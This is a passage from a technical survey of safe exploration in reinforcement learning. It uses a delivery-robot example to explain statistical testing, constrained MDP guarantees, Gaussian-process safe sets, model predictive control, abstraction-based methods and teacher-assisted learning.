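The robot needs 299 crossings without a fall, which would take about 3,000 trips because only one trip in ten is wet. The true risk of a fall is 30% per crossing, so its chance of completing even 10 crossings without one is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The robot would discover the danger quickly, after 3.3 crossings on average, but only by falling.

The test can also reject a ledge that meets the limit. If the true risk were 0.5%, half the permitted level, the robot would still fall at least once in 299 crossings 78% of the time. A stricter limit of 0.1% would require 2,995 crossings without a fall.

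### Similar states, warning signs and simulators

The second step of the argument is open to challenge because most agents generalise from states they have visited to states they have not. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that does this explicitly. It stores the states it has visited safely and treats a new state as known if it lies within a distance θ of a stored one. In any other state, it hands control to a baseline policy supplied by the designer. The method assumes that all failure states lie in the unknown region and that nearby states behave alike. García and Fernández tested it only on tasks where earlier work had shown that their distance measure was suitable.

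Generalisation can make matters worse when states that look alike are not equally safe. A wet ledge may look almost the same as a dry one to a robot's camera. After 900 dry crossings without a fall, a robot that generalises by appearance will rate the wet ledge as safe.

An agent's starting beliefs also affect which risks it takes while learning. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares agents that explore a grid by the same cautious method but with different starting beliefs. One agent regularly passed through a square next to an unsafe one, where a slip could have ended in failure. Another went one square further before turning and kept clear of the unsafe square.

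Warning signs have a similar limitation. The robot's wheels may slip before it falls, but a slip is a warning only to an agent that already connects slips with falls. The agent can learn this connection by falling, or a designer can supply it. After one fall, the robot could avoid others by turning back whenever its wheels slip. But the warning also has to come while there is still a safe way out. García and Fernández criticized their own distance rule on this point. Its estimated risk jumps from 0 to 1 at θ, when it may be too late for the baseline policy to help, so a later version raised the risk gradually.

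A simulator lets the agent fail without doing harm. The delivery robot could fall thousands of times in simulation and start work without ever having fallen in reality. But a simulator is an environment model, and its builder has to know that wet ledges are slippery. If the builder left out rain, the robot would learn to take the ledge whatever the weather.

A little prior knowledge can be enough to avoid disaster. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about them. Choosing the safer option requires very little knowledge of tigers. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a survey, therefore overstates the problem when it calls some violations inevitable without full knowledge of the environment or perfect prior knowledge. The delivery robot can avoid every fall even if all it knows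 is that the long route is safe, although it may then earn much less reward than it could.

### Failures that cannot be undone

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. In simulation, designers make this roughly true by resetting the environment after each crash.

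Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped the assumption that an agent can recover from any mistake. They studied agents that are asymptotically optimal in every environment a computer could simulate, meaning that the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Even an agent stuck in a trap can meet this requirement by doing as well as the trap allows. They proved that, with probability 1, such an agent is either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it permanently loses any recognisable opportunity to bring about its own destruction. The proof assumes that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever.

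Suppose the agent has stopped trying some course of action. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but would give maximal reward forever after one more try. An agent that has to be optimal in every computable environment cannot ignore this possibility, so it keeps trying every course of action for as long as it can. If each attempt at something dangerous has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent (ε = 0.3 for the wet ledge), its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

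No engineer needs a robot that is optimal in every computable environment, and the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that gives up that goal. Cohen and colleagues give the example of AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs all computable environments by their prior probability. AIXI may stop exploring once the likely gain no longer justifies the risk, so its safety depends on how much weight its prior gives to danger. Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor instead.

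### Why safe learning fails even in a bandit

The conflict between safety and learning also appears in bandits, a simpler type of problem with no changing states. In each round, the learner picks one of several actions without knowing their average rewards or costs. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always using the best safe policy. Linear regret means it keeps losing a fixed amount per round, while sublinear regret means the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, so the learner is approaching the best safe policy.

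*Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) proved that, in general, an algorithm that keeps its cost within a limit in every round with high probability has linear regret. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) notes that this result holds even for simple bandits with random costs.

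A variant of the ledge example shows how this can happen. Suppose the robot may average at most 0.01 falls per wet trip, and the long route, which still pays 6 on average, now causes exactly that many. The wet ledge either never causes a fall or causes one 30% of the time, and the robot does not know which. If it takes the ledge with probability x, its expected falls in the dangerous case are

0.01(1 − x) + 0.3x

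This is over the limit for every x above zero. The robot cannot tell the two cases apart until it crosses, so if it must stay within the limit in both, it cannot cross in either. If the ledge is safe, the robot loses 4 units of reward on every wet trip for as long as it runs.

Now suppose the long route never causes falls. The robot can then take the wet ledge one time in 30, because 0.3/30 = 0.01, and it learns something from each crossing. It lacked this slack before. Bernasconi and colleagues proved that sublinear regret becomes possible if the learner knows a strategy that is strictly within the limit. Stradi and colleagues consider this a mild requirement, since many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. A delivery robot may have such a policy because it can stay parked, but a helicopter in flight cannot safely do nothing.

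### What a known safe policy guarantees

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves guarantees for tasks with changing states. The agent acts for K episodes of H steps each in an environment with S states and A actions, without knowing the transition probabilities, rewards or costs. The expected total cost of each episode should stay within a budget τ, and at least one policy is strictly safe, meaning that its expected cost c₀ is less than τ.

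If the agent knows a strictly safe policy, it can stay within the budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ, for any δ the designer chooses. If it knows only that one exists, and knows the value of c₀, the total violation stays below a constant that does not depend on the number of episodes. In both settings, the leading term of the regret is

Õ( H³ √(S³AK) / (τ − c₀) )

where Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Because the regret grows with √K, four times as many episodes produce only twice the regret.

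In the zero-violation setting, the algorithm combines optimism about reward with pessimism about cost. It estimates rewards, costs and transition probabilities from experience. For an action that the agent has taken N times in a given state and step, the uncertainty β is proportional to 1/√N:

reward used for planning = estimated reward + α β
cost used for planning = estimated cost + (1 + HS) β

The bonus α β draws the agent towards actions it has rarely tried, while the extra cost keeps it from trying them too often. In each episode, the algorithm uses the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within τ.

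At the start, uncertainty is so large that even the known safe policy may fail the pessimistic test. The algorithm runs this policy anyway because the designer has said it is safe. Experience gradually lowers the policy's pessimistic cost. Once that cost is below the midpoint between c₀ and τ, similar policies also pass the test and the agent can begin to improve.

An agent that does not know a safe policy has none to run during this period. Liu and colleagues use a different algorithm here, which is optimistic about cost as well. It limits cost with a multiplier, as other constrained learners do, and with a safety margin that tightens the budget at first and shrinks over time. The algorithm exceeds the budget in early episodes but later stays below it, which limits the total violation.

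This measure of violation lets later episodes that stay under the limit offset earlier ones that exceeded it. Stradi and colleagues object to this because avoiding one collision does not repair an earlier crash. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) adds that the net violation can be zero while the excesses alone grow in proportion to the number of episodes. The delivery robot's cycling multiplier had this effect, producing zero net violation but 20 excess falls every three rounds. Stradi and colleagues proved a constant bound on the excesses alone. Their algorithm spends a limited number of episodes finding a strictly safe policy, then explores safely from there.

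An agent can also fail without violating its constraint. Costs cannot be negative, so a strictly safe policy can exist only if the budget is above zero, and a robot can then fall without exceeding that budget. The guarantees are also weak when the budget is very small, because the regret bound grows as the margin τ − c₀ shrinks. Stradi and colleagues proved that some dependence on this margin is unavoidable.

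Later work still either assumes a known safe policy or allows violations during learning. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) assumes access to a strictly safe policy. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) assumes only that some safe policy exists, and allows violations during exploration. An agent that isn't given a safe policy can still learn one. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives an algorithm that returns a near-optimal policy with zero violation, but it may exceed the budget while learning.

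### When a safe starting point is not enough

If the robot is never allowed to risk a fall, it can keep taking the long route, which it knows is safe, but those trips teach it nothing about the ledge. It earns 6 per trip forever, while the best safe policy earns 9.6, so its regret grows by 3.6 per trip.

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, analysed this problem for repeated single decisions. The learner starts with a set of actions it knows to be safe and a class of functions that might describe the true constraint. In each round, it may take only actions that are safe under every function that still fits its observations. Sometimes the set of permitted actions stops growing because each action outside it is unsafe under at least one remaining function. If the best permitted action is then worse than the best safe action by an amount c, the regret over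 T rounds is at least cT.

In one example, actions are vectors and the constraint is an unknown linear function of the action. The only action known to be safe is the zero vector. Every linear function gives zero there, so the learner can repeat the action forever without learning anything about the constraint. If the learner instead knows that every action within a distance b of zero is safe, it can take small steps in different directions, measure how the constraint changes, and work out which larger steps are safe. With linear losses, its regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T / b.

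Linearity is a strong assumption, and many methods use a weaker one called Lipschitz continuity. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a function can change. If the cost at a tested point is c, the cost at a distance D from it is at most c + LD. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), for example, assumes known constants of this kind for the transitions, rewards and costs. Algorithms that gradually expand a safe region rely on similar bounds. An agent cannot establish L from experience alone, because the function might change sharply between two tested points.

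### Knowledge that can fill the gap

The table lists the main kinds of prior knowledge, with an example of each for the delivery robot. Shields and safety filters use the same kinds of knowledge.

| Prior knowledge | Example for the delivery robot | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Safe starting policy | Always take the long route | With a margin below the budget, learning with no violation of an expected-cost limit, with high probability |
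| Safe starting region | The long route and the dry ledge are safe | Somewhere to begin; the region can grow only if safe actions give information about untried ones |
| Smoothness bound | Each extra millimetre of water adds at most a stated amount of risk | A limit on the danger of untried conditions close to tested ones |
| Transition model or abstraction | Crossing in the wet can lead to a fall | The ability to reject an action before trying it, as long as the model covers the real danger |
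| Simulator | A virtual ledge with rain | Failures without real damage; the lessons hold only where the simulation matches reality |
| Teacher | A person who sends the robot by the long route in the wet | Safe actions in unfamiliar states, as far as the teacher recognises or avoids the danger |

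## Exploring outward from what is known to be safe

An agent that starts in a region known to be safe can expand it by taking only actions it can already certify as safe and using the results to certify more. The main methods differ in what they assume about how states the agent has visited relate to those it hasn't, and each method's safety guarantee holds only if its assumption is true.

### Keeping a way back

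*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) requires only that the agent can return to its home state. Its example is a novice pilot who keeps a model helicopter low enough to land safely if it is shut down.

Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random time T, when its exploration policy has brought it to state S_T. The exploration policy is safe at level p if some return policy satisfies

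P( the agent reaches home from S_T ) ≥ p

The agent doesn't know the true transition probabilities, so it averages its chance of being able to return over its beliefs about them. A helicopter crash counts as a failure because the helicopter cannot return afterward, but damage that still lets the agent get home does not.

Moldovan and Abbeel rejected the simpler rule of banning dangerous states and actions, because a safe and an unsafe policy can use the same state and the same action and differ only in how often they take a risk. The agent also has to know which path leads back. If it knows only that one of two paths does, it may choose the wrong one.

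Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any policy meets their rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Their proof starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a given formula. They convert the formula into an exploration problem in which each passage opens only if a particular variable is true, and the agent considers every assignment equally likely. The way home is open under some assignment exactly when the formula can be satisfied, so an agent that could always tell whether it had any chance of returning could solve every 3SAT problem.

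Their practical algorithm calculates a lower bound on the chance of return instead. It replaces the many possible environments with a single one that has the average transition probabilities P̄, and adds a correction for each action:

σ(s, a) = Σ over s′ of E[ min( 0, P(s′ | s, a) − P̄(s′ | s, a) ) ]

The correction is zero if the agent knows what the action does, and negative otherwise. In one of the paper's grid worlds, the way back crosses a square of unknown height, and one of the five equally likely heights blocks it, so the chance of return is 0.8. In the averaged environment, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and the agent can try again, so return looks certain, although a blocked path actually stays blocked. The correction is −0.32 per attempt, and the agent needs 1.25 attempts on average in the averaged environment, so the lower bound on the chance of return is 1 − 0.4 =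 0.6. The algorithm is safe here but overestimates the chance of failure by a factor of two, at 0.4 instead of 0.2.

With this bound, planning takes two steps. The agent first solves an ordinary MDP to find the best return policy from every state. It then solves a constrained MDP to seek out unfamiliar states while keeping the bound at p or higher. After each action, it updates its beliefs and plans again.

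Moldovan and Abbeel tested the algorithm on a simulated rover crossing a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. They measured exploration by the reduction in the entropy, or uncertainty, of the rover's height map, which was 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. With no safety rule it was 3,214, because the rover soon got stuck in a crater. The safety rule therefore improved exploration in this test, but it slowed planning from 1.6 seconds per step to about 5.9 at level 0.98. The guarantee depends on the agent's prior beliefs about the terrain. It also applies to each plan separately, with the rover's current position as the new home, so at level 0.98 the agent can take the 2% risk again at later steps.

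### Certifying nearby states with a Gaussian process

Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in 2015 to search for the best of many options, such as controller settings for a quadrotor, when the agent can measure a numerical safety margin. SafeOpt tries only options whose margin it can certify. It can try any certified option next, but a robot exploring its surroundings has to travel to the next place and must not get trapped there. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended SafeOpt to this case. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes the agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe.

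Both algorithms model the margin with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that some learned shields also use. From the measurements so far, it gives each state s a mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s), which is smaller near measured states. The agent turns these into a lower and an upper bound:

l(s) = μ(s) − √β σ(s) and u(s) = μ(s) + √β σ(s)

A larger β makes the bounds wider and the agent more cautious. Let h be the smallest safe margin, d(s, s′) the distance between two states and L the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the margin can change. SafeMDP then repeats these steps:

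1. Certify a state s if some state s′ in the current safe set satisfies l(s′) − L d(s, s′) ≥ h.
2. Keep only the certified states that the agent can reach from the current safe set, and from which it can return through certified states.
3. Among these, find the "expanders", where a measurement as high as u(s) would certify at least one new state.
4. Travel to the expander with the widest gap between u and l by the shortest certified path, measure the margin there and update the Gaussian process.

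The algorithm stops when no expander remains or the widest gap is small enough.

Suppose the delivery robot measures its grip margin at the start of the ledge as 1.0, with an error of 0.2, and will slip if the margin drops below zero. If the designer says the margin changes by at most 0.4 per metre, the lower bound of 0.8 certifies the ledge up to 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 m away. The starting point is also an expander, because the upper bound of 1.2 would certify 3 m. Measuring again until the error is 0.05 would raise the lower bound to 0.95 and extend the certified stretch to nearly 2.4 m.

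If the margin can really change by 0.8 per metre, the same measurement guarantees safety only up to 1 m. At 2 m the margin could be as low as 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8, so a step the robot has certified may end in a fall. More accurate measurements at the start would not correct this error, and would lead the robot to go further.

Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeMDP never visits an unsafe state and finds the whole safely reachable region, up to a chosen accuracy. The designer has to supply a safe starting set, the constant L and a bound B on the complexity of the margin function. The proof also requires very wide confidence intervals:

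β = 2B + 300 I log³(t/δ)

Here t is the number of measurements and I is the most information they could provide. For t = 525 and δ = 0.05, β would be at least 238,000 even if I were only 1.

In their experiment, Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, aiming for safety in each iteration instead of over the whole run. This made the intervals hundreds of times narrower than the theorem requires. Their simulated rover explored a 120 m by 70 m area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. It could climb slopes of up to 30°, but they set the safety limit at 25°. In 525 iterations, it covered over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. A version of the method that ignored whether the rover could get back got stuck, and one that ignored the slope limit tried to cross the edge of a crater. Random exploration also led to an unsafe move. A version that measured the most uncertain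 safe states, whether or not they were expanders, stayed safe but covered much less ground.

The experiment shows that every part of the algorithm is useful, but it doesn't test the theorem. The Gaussian process's predictions determined which moves were safe, and L only helped to identify expanders. Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the Gaussian process to make the rover safe and effective. A designer without data from similar terrain would have to guess those settings.

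### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

SafeMDP cannot handle a robot whose response to an action is itself uncertain. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, split the dynamics into a known part h and an unknown error g:

next state = h(x, u) + g(x, u)

where x is the current state and u is the action. An engineer might write h from the laws of physics, while a Gaussian process learns g from experience.

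One way to define safety is with a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a bowl. If the policy lowers v at every step from every state x with v(x) ≤ c, the system stays in that region and eventually reaches the target. Control theorists call such a region a region of attraction. For a pendulum balancing upright, it contains the angles and speeds from which the policy can still prevent a fall.

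The agent can only predict the next value of v within limits, so it uses the highest plausible value, v⁺(x). A computer cannot check every point in a continuous space either. It checks a grid with spacing τ and requires a little extra at each point:

v⁺(x) < v(x) − L_Δ τ

The constant L_Δ combines the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the policy and the Lyapunov function, and accounts for what might happen between grid points. After each update, the algorithm finds the largest c for which this test succeeds. It then tries the action with the most uncertain outcome among those that will keep the system inside the region, and uses the result to improve its model.

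The guarantee depends on the model's confidence intervals containing the true dynamics. The designer must also supply a Lyapunov function and an initial policy that is stable near the target. Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum, using a prior model with too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell. They fixed the confidence intervals at two standard deviations on each side, so the guarantee applied to each state individually, not to all states jointly.

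The grid limits the method to small systems. A pendulum has two state variables, an angle and a speed, so a grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points. A robot with twelve state variables would need 10²⁴ points.

### Planning a return at every step

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) avoids the grid by checking only the path that the system is about to take. Its algorithm, SafeMPC, uses predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. The designer provides a safe set and a backup policy that keeps the system inside it.

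At each step, SafeMPC looks for T actions that will return the system to the safe set. It predicts a region of plausible states after each action, and every region must lie within the permitted limits. If it finds a plan, it carries out the first action. If it finds none at the next step, it follows the rest of the old plan and then switches to the backup policy. It can therefore always return to the safe set, provided that the predictions cover the true dynamics and the backup policy works. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that finding a suitable safe set and backup policy is difficult for general systems.

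A longer return plan lets the system go further from the safe set, but uncertainty accumulates over the extra steps. On a simulated pendulum, SafeMPC gathered the most information with a plan of T = 4 steps. With T = 1 it could move only one step outside the safe set, and with T = 5 the predicted regions became so large that it explored too cautiously.

The extended version, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), explains why the return plan and the task plan should be made together. Suppose an agent at position 0 may not enter negative positions. The reward is 2 at position −1 and 1 at position 1. An agent whose planner ignores the limit always tries to move to −1. If a safety mechanism replaces that move with the nearest permitted one, the agent stays at 0 and earns nothing, although moving to 1 is safe. SafeMPC avoids this by choosing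 the action with the best expected result among those that let the agent return to safety.

The 2019 experiments used a simulated cart that had to balance a pole while moving to a point 0.4 m from the end of its rail. They compared SafeMPC, using a two-step return plan, with a controller that limited the predicted chance of failure but had no return plan. Each percentage below comes from 48 runs. The final cost is based on the squared distance from the goal and excludes failed runs.

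| Steps planned for the task | Failed runs, no return plan | Failed runs, SafeMPC | Final cost, no return plan | Final cost, SafeMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

With 15 steps of task planning, SafeMPC eliminated the failures with little loss of performance. With shorter plans, it stayed safe but did the task badly. The experimenters designed the backup policy from a simplified version of the cart's true equations, which a designer facing an unfamiliar system would not have. 48 runs without a failure are also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

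A return plan can also protect a system from a learner that ignores safety. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) presents an early predictive safety filter that enlarges its safe set by adding states for which it has already found a safe plan.

### Modelling only the variables that matter for safety

A designer may understand the dangers of a task without understanding the rest of it. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) uses this knowledge to keep an agent within an expected-cost budget from its first episode. The designer supplies an abstract CMDP that contains only the variables relevant to safety, and the agent learns everything else.

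To build the abstract model, the designer starts with the variables that determine the cost, then keeps adding variables that influence those already included until none remain. The model can treat two full states as one if every action has the same cost in both and the same chance of leading to each abstract state.

For the delivery robot, the abstract model contains the route, whether the ground is wet and the 30% chance of falling, but not the payments or the customers' addresses. With a budget of 0.01 falls per trip, the robot can calculate before its first delivery that it may take the wet ledge at most one time in three. It can then learn the payments without exceeding the budget.

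The agent plans with a linear programme similar to the standard one for CMDPs. One set of variables describes the time spent in each full state, and another the time spent in each abstract state. Constraints make the two sets agree, and the cost limit applies to the time spent in the abstract states, whose transition probabilities the agent knows.

This produces two policies, one based on the abstract state and one on the full state. The abstract policy is safe from the start but has to act identically in full states that the model has merged. If some parcels are urgent and pay more, it cannot save its risky crossings for those. The full policy can, but its calculated cost may be wrong while the agent is still learning the full transition probabilities. One version of AlwaysSafe therefore uses the abstract policy until the full policy's expected cost is within budget under every transition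 model that still fits the data. Simão and colleagues proved that this version stays within budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof assumes that the abstract model is correct. If the designer put the chance of falling on the wet ledge at 10%, the robot would calculate that crossing every time leads to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 falls per trip. It would therefore cross every time and fall 30 times in every 1,000 trips, three times the budget.

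Simão and colleagues tested AlwaysSafe on small simulated tasks. In one, each step beside a cliff has a cost of 2, each step one row further away has a cost of 1, and the budget is 2. The best policy for this task chooses at random between two paths. They report that AlwaysSafe respected its constraints throughout training and eventually reached optimal performance. They used narrower confidence intervals than the theory requires, which affects when the agent switches policies but not the safety of the abstract policy.

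### Sampling possible models

More recent methods aim for larger tasks and need less specialised knowledge. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) learns a probabilistic model of the dynamics and plans optimistically about what is still unknown, but pessimistically about safety. The paper proves safety during learning under assumptions about the smoothness of the dynamics and constraints, and describes a practical variant that can learn from camera images.

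Pessimistic planning of this kind requires finding the worst plausible model for each policy. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this is generally intractable, so practical versions approximate it and lose the theoretical guarantee. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws M possible models at random from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is within budget in all of them. It also lowers the budget slightly, because even the best sample will differ a little from the true dynamics.

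SBSRL handles exploration with a second constraint, which requires each policy to visit states where the model's total uncertainty is above a threshold. If the policy with the highest expected reward already does this, the constraint has no effect. Once no safe policy can meet the constraint, the algorithm stops exploring and returns the best safe policy it has found.

SBSRL requires the designer to supply a prior model with a known limit on its error, but not a Lyapunov function or a safe set with a backup policy. At least one policy must also keep expected cost below the budget under every model within that limit. Vignola and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, every episode's policy meets the budget with high probability. A limit on expected cost is a weaker form of safety than SafeMPC aims for.

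The proof also requires a very large number of samples:

M ≥ log δ / log( 1 − exp( −n(B²/2 + φ) ) )

Here n is the number of state variables, B limits the error of the prior model, and φ grows as the designer asks for a sample closer to the true dynamics. With δ = 0.05, B = 2 and φ = 3, the bound requires about 66,000 samples for a system with two state variables and about 1.5 billion for a system with four. Vignola and colleagues call the bound conservative and found that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

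In five runs each of simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, the Gaussian-process version of SBSRL stayed within the cost limit in every episode and reached near-optimal returns. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit on both tasks.

For a real remote-controlled race car, Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. The car received 45 numbers as input, made decisions 60 times per second and had to drive around a pile of tyres. Cost measured the kinetic energy it lost in collisions. Over three runs, SBSRL improved on its initial policy and stayed within the safety limit, while a version that used only the ensemble's average estimate of cost had higher costs during training. The theorem does not cover the neural-network version, so the evidence for its safety is these three runs. The car also started with some knowledge,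 because SBSRL had first learned from recorded drives by the real car.

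## Learning with a teacher

The race car could learn from recorded drives, but in situations the recordings didn't cover, it had only its own model to rely on. A teacher present during learning can help in those situations. The teacher may be a person or a program, and some papers call it a mentor or a baseline policy. García and Fernández distinguish advice during learning from starting knowledge, which only gives the agent a better place to begin, and from recorded demonstrations, which the agent copies.

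Initial knowledge from demonstrations does not protect an agent once it begins to explore, because nothing stops it from taking an exploratory action that leads to situations the demonstrations do not cover. An agent that only copies demonstrations can also reach such situations as small errors add up.

García and Fernández saw this on a simulated helicopter that has to hover near a fixed point in the wind. Each state has 12 numbers, each action has four, and an episode lasts up to 6,000 steps. They recorded a safe controller for 100 episodes, which produced 600,000 pairs of states and actions. A policy that looked up the nearest recorded state and copied its action crashed the helicopter continually. The first copied action is slightly wrong, so the helicopter drifts a little further than it ever did under the controller. The nearest recorded state is then a worse match, so the next copied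 action is more wrong.

### Asking and intervening

The learner can act alone until it judges that a state is unfamiliar, and then ask the teacher for advice. Alternatively, the teacher can watch and step in when the learner is about to do something dangerous.

A learner that asks its teacher for help has to recognise when it doesn't know something, which the delivery robot cannot do if a wet ledge looks dry to its camera. If the teacher intervenes instead, the teacher has to recognise the danger while the robot can still avoid it.

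Intervening also takes much more of a person's time. If the delivery robot asks whenever the ground is wet, the teacher answers on 100 of every 1,000 trips, while a teacher who waits for mistakes has to watch all 1,000. For the helicopter, 5,000 full training episodes amount to 30 million steps. At ten steps per second, a person would have to watch for 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks. García and Fernández avoided this by using automatic controllers as teachers, but someone then has to write a safe controller.

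### PI-SRL: copying the teacher, then improving

The distance rule described earlier, with its threshold θ for unfamiliar states, is part of García and Fernández's algorithm Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning (PI-SRL), in which the learner can ask a teacher for help. The learner's memory is a case base, in which each case holds a state s, an action a and an estimate V(s) of the return from that state. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between consecutive states when the teacher is in control.

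In the first stage, the agent copies the teacher:

1. It starts with an empty case base and, at each step, looks for the nearest stored state.
2. If that state is within θ, the agent takes the stored action.
3. If not, the teacher chooses the action, and the agent stores the state and action as a new case.
4. When the case base is full, the agent deletes the cases it has used least.

At first the teacher makes every decision. On two simpler tasks, parking a car and balancing a pole on a cart, the agent hardly needed the teacher after 40 to 50 trials. The helicopter's case base had room for 49,735 cases, less than a tenth of the 600,000 recordings, yet the copied policy flew without crashing. This is probably because the learner was partly in control while it collected the cases, so they included the teacher's responses to the learner's errors. A person would need almost 14 hours to supply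 49,735 actions at one per second.

In the second stage, the agent tries to improve on the teacher. In a familiar state it takes the stored action plus random noise of standard deviation σ. In an unfamiliar state the teacher takes over until the agent is back on familiar ground. The agent learns only from episodes whose return comes within 5% of the best so far. From these it adds the unfamiliar states to the case base, with the teacher's actions, and replaces a stored action with the noisy one if

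r + γV(s′) − V(s) > 0

which means that the noisy action turned out better than expected. The designer chooses how much risk to take by setting σ. With σ at zero the agent tries nothing new, so the teacher's ability limits what it can achieve.

### What PI-SRL achieved

With moderate noise, the helicopter never crashed and averaged a return of about −36,000 over 5,000 episodes, compared with −78,000 for the teacher. More noise raised the average to about −15,000 but caused some crashes. An evolutionary learner that had won a 2009 helicopter competition averaged about −14,300 and crashed considerably more often.

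On the parking task, the teacher took a long route around an obstacle. The agent eventually found a shorter route on the other side and dropped the old cases. But the noise setting with the highest total reward also caused an average of 78.8 collisions in 500 trials. A setting low enough to prevent collisions left the agent little better than its teacher.

Failures became rarer on the pole-balancing task as the agent learned to keep the pole upright and the cart near the middle of its track. At a high noise setting, García and Fernández counted 126 failures in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the next 8,000.

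The fourth task was to run a company in a business simulator. Low and moderate noise caused no bankruptcies. The agent earned the most with high noise, which caused only a few. García and Fernández also tested a risk-sensitive learner that had to estimate the chance of bankruptcy from experience. It went bankrupt too rarely to learn this, which illustrates the earlier point that an agent without outside knowledge has to visit failures before it can label them.

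These results hold only while conditions stay close to those in the lessons. García and Fernández tripled the random noise in the car's steering after the first stage and set σ to zero. The car, which had previously parked without collisions, then hit the wall repeatedly, even though the teacher still took over in unfamiliar states.

### Why a sharp threshold can ask too late

The distance θ measures how much the state usually changes in one step, not how far away failure is or how much room the teacher needs to prevent it.

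Suppose the delivery robot needs 0.5 m to stop, its nearest stored state is 0.6 m from the edge of a drop, and θ is 0.3 m. As the robot rolls towards the edge, it classifies every position as familiar until it is 0.3 m from the edge. It then asks for help, but no teacher can stop it in time. With a smaller θ, it would ask earlier, but it would also ask more often everywhere else.

*Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2019) presents a later version with a gradual risk, in which the estimated risk sets the probability of following the teacher's advice at each step. If this probability rose linearly from 0 at a stored state to 1 at θ, the robot would already follow advice half the time when it was 0.15 m from its nearest stored state. The new algorithm also merges the two stages by starting with an empty case base, so the teacher chooses every action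 at first and gradually fewer.

In simulation, this version avoided all helicopter crashes and bankruptcies without reducing the final policy's performance. It still assumes that similar actions in nearby states have similar effects, and that the teacher's actions are at least safer than random exploration.

### Resetting the learner before it fails

A teacher who intervenes does not need to know how to do the task. Someone who can't ride a bicycle can still catch a child who is falling off one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) introduces an automatic teacher based on this principle. The designer gives the teacher a list of interventions, each with a set of trigger states and a rule for where to put the learner when it enters one of those states.

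An intervention keeps the learner safe during training if the trigger states include every failure state and no single action can take the learner from a non-trigger state to a failure state. The learner must then pass through a trigger state before it can fail, and the teacher resets it there. The teacher needs no model of the environment, but whoever designs the trigger states may need to know roughly how the environment behaves near them.

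A learner could come to rely on being caught. Turchetta and colleagues therefore give it a budget τ for expected rescues and a budget κ′ for expected failures during training. If the task allows κ failures after training, the condition

τ + κ′ ≤ κ

ensures that a policy within both budgets remains acceptable without the teacher, because each rescue counts as a failure that might have happened.

The order of the teacher's interventions affects what the agent learns. One test used a grid of frozen lakes on which a move goes in the intended direction only 80% of the time. When the teacher always sent the agent back to the start, the agent never explored far enough to find the goal. When the teacher moved it back only one step, the agent found the goal, but its progress stalled because it relied on recoveries that were impossible without the teacher. The best sequence began with one-step resets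 and then switched to resets to the start. The teacher found this sequence by trying different ones on 30 successive agents.

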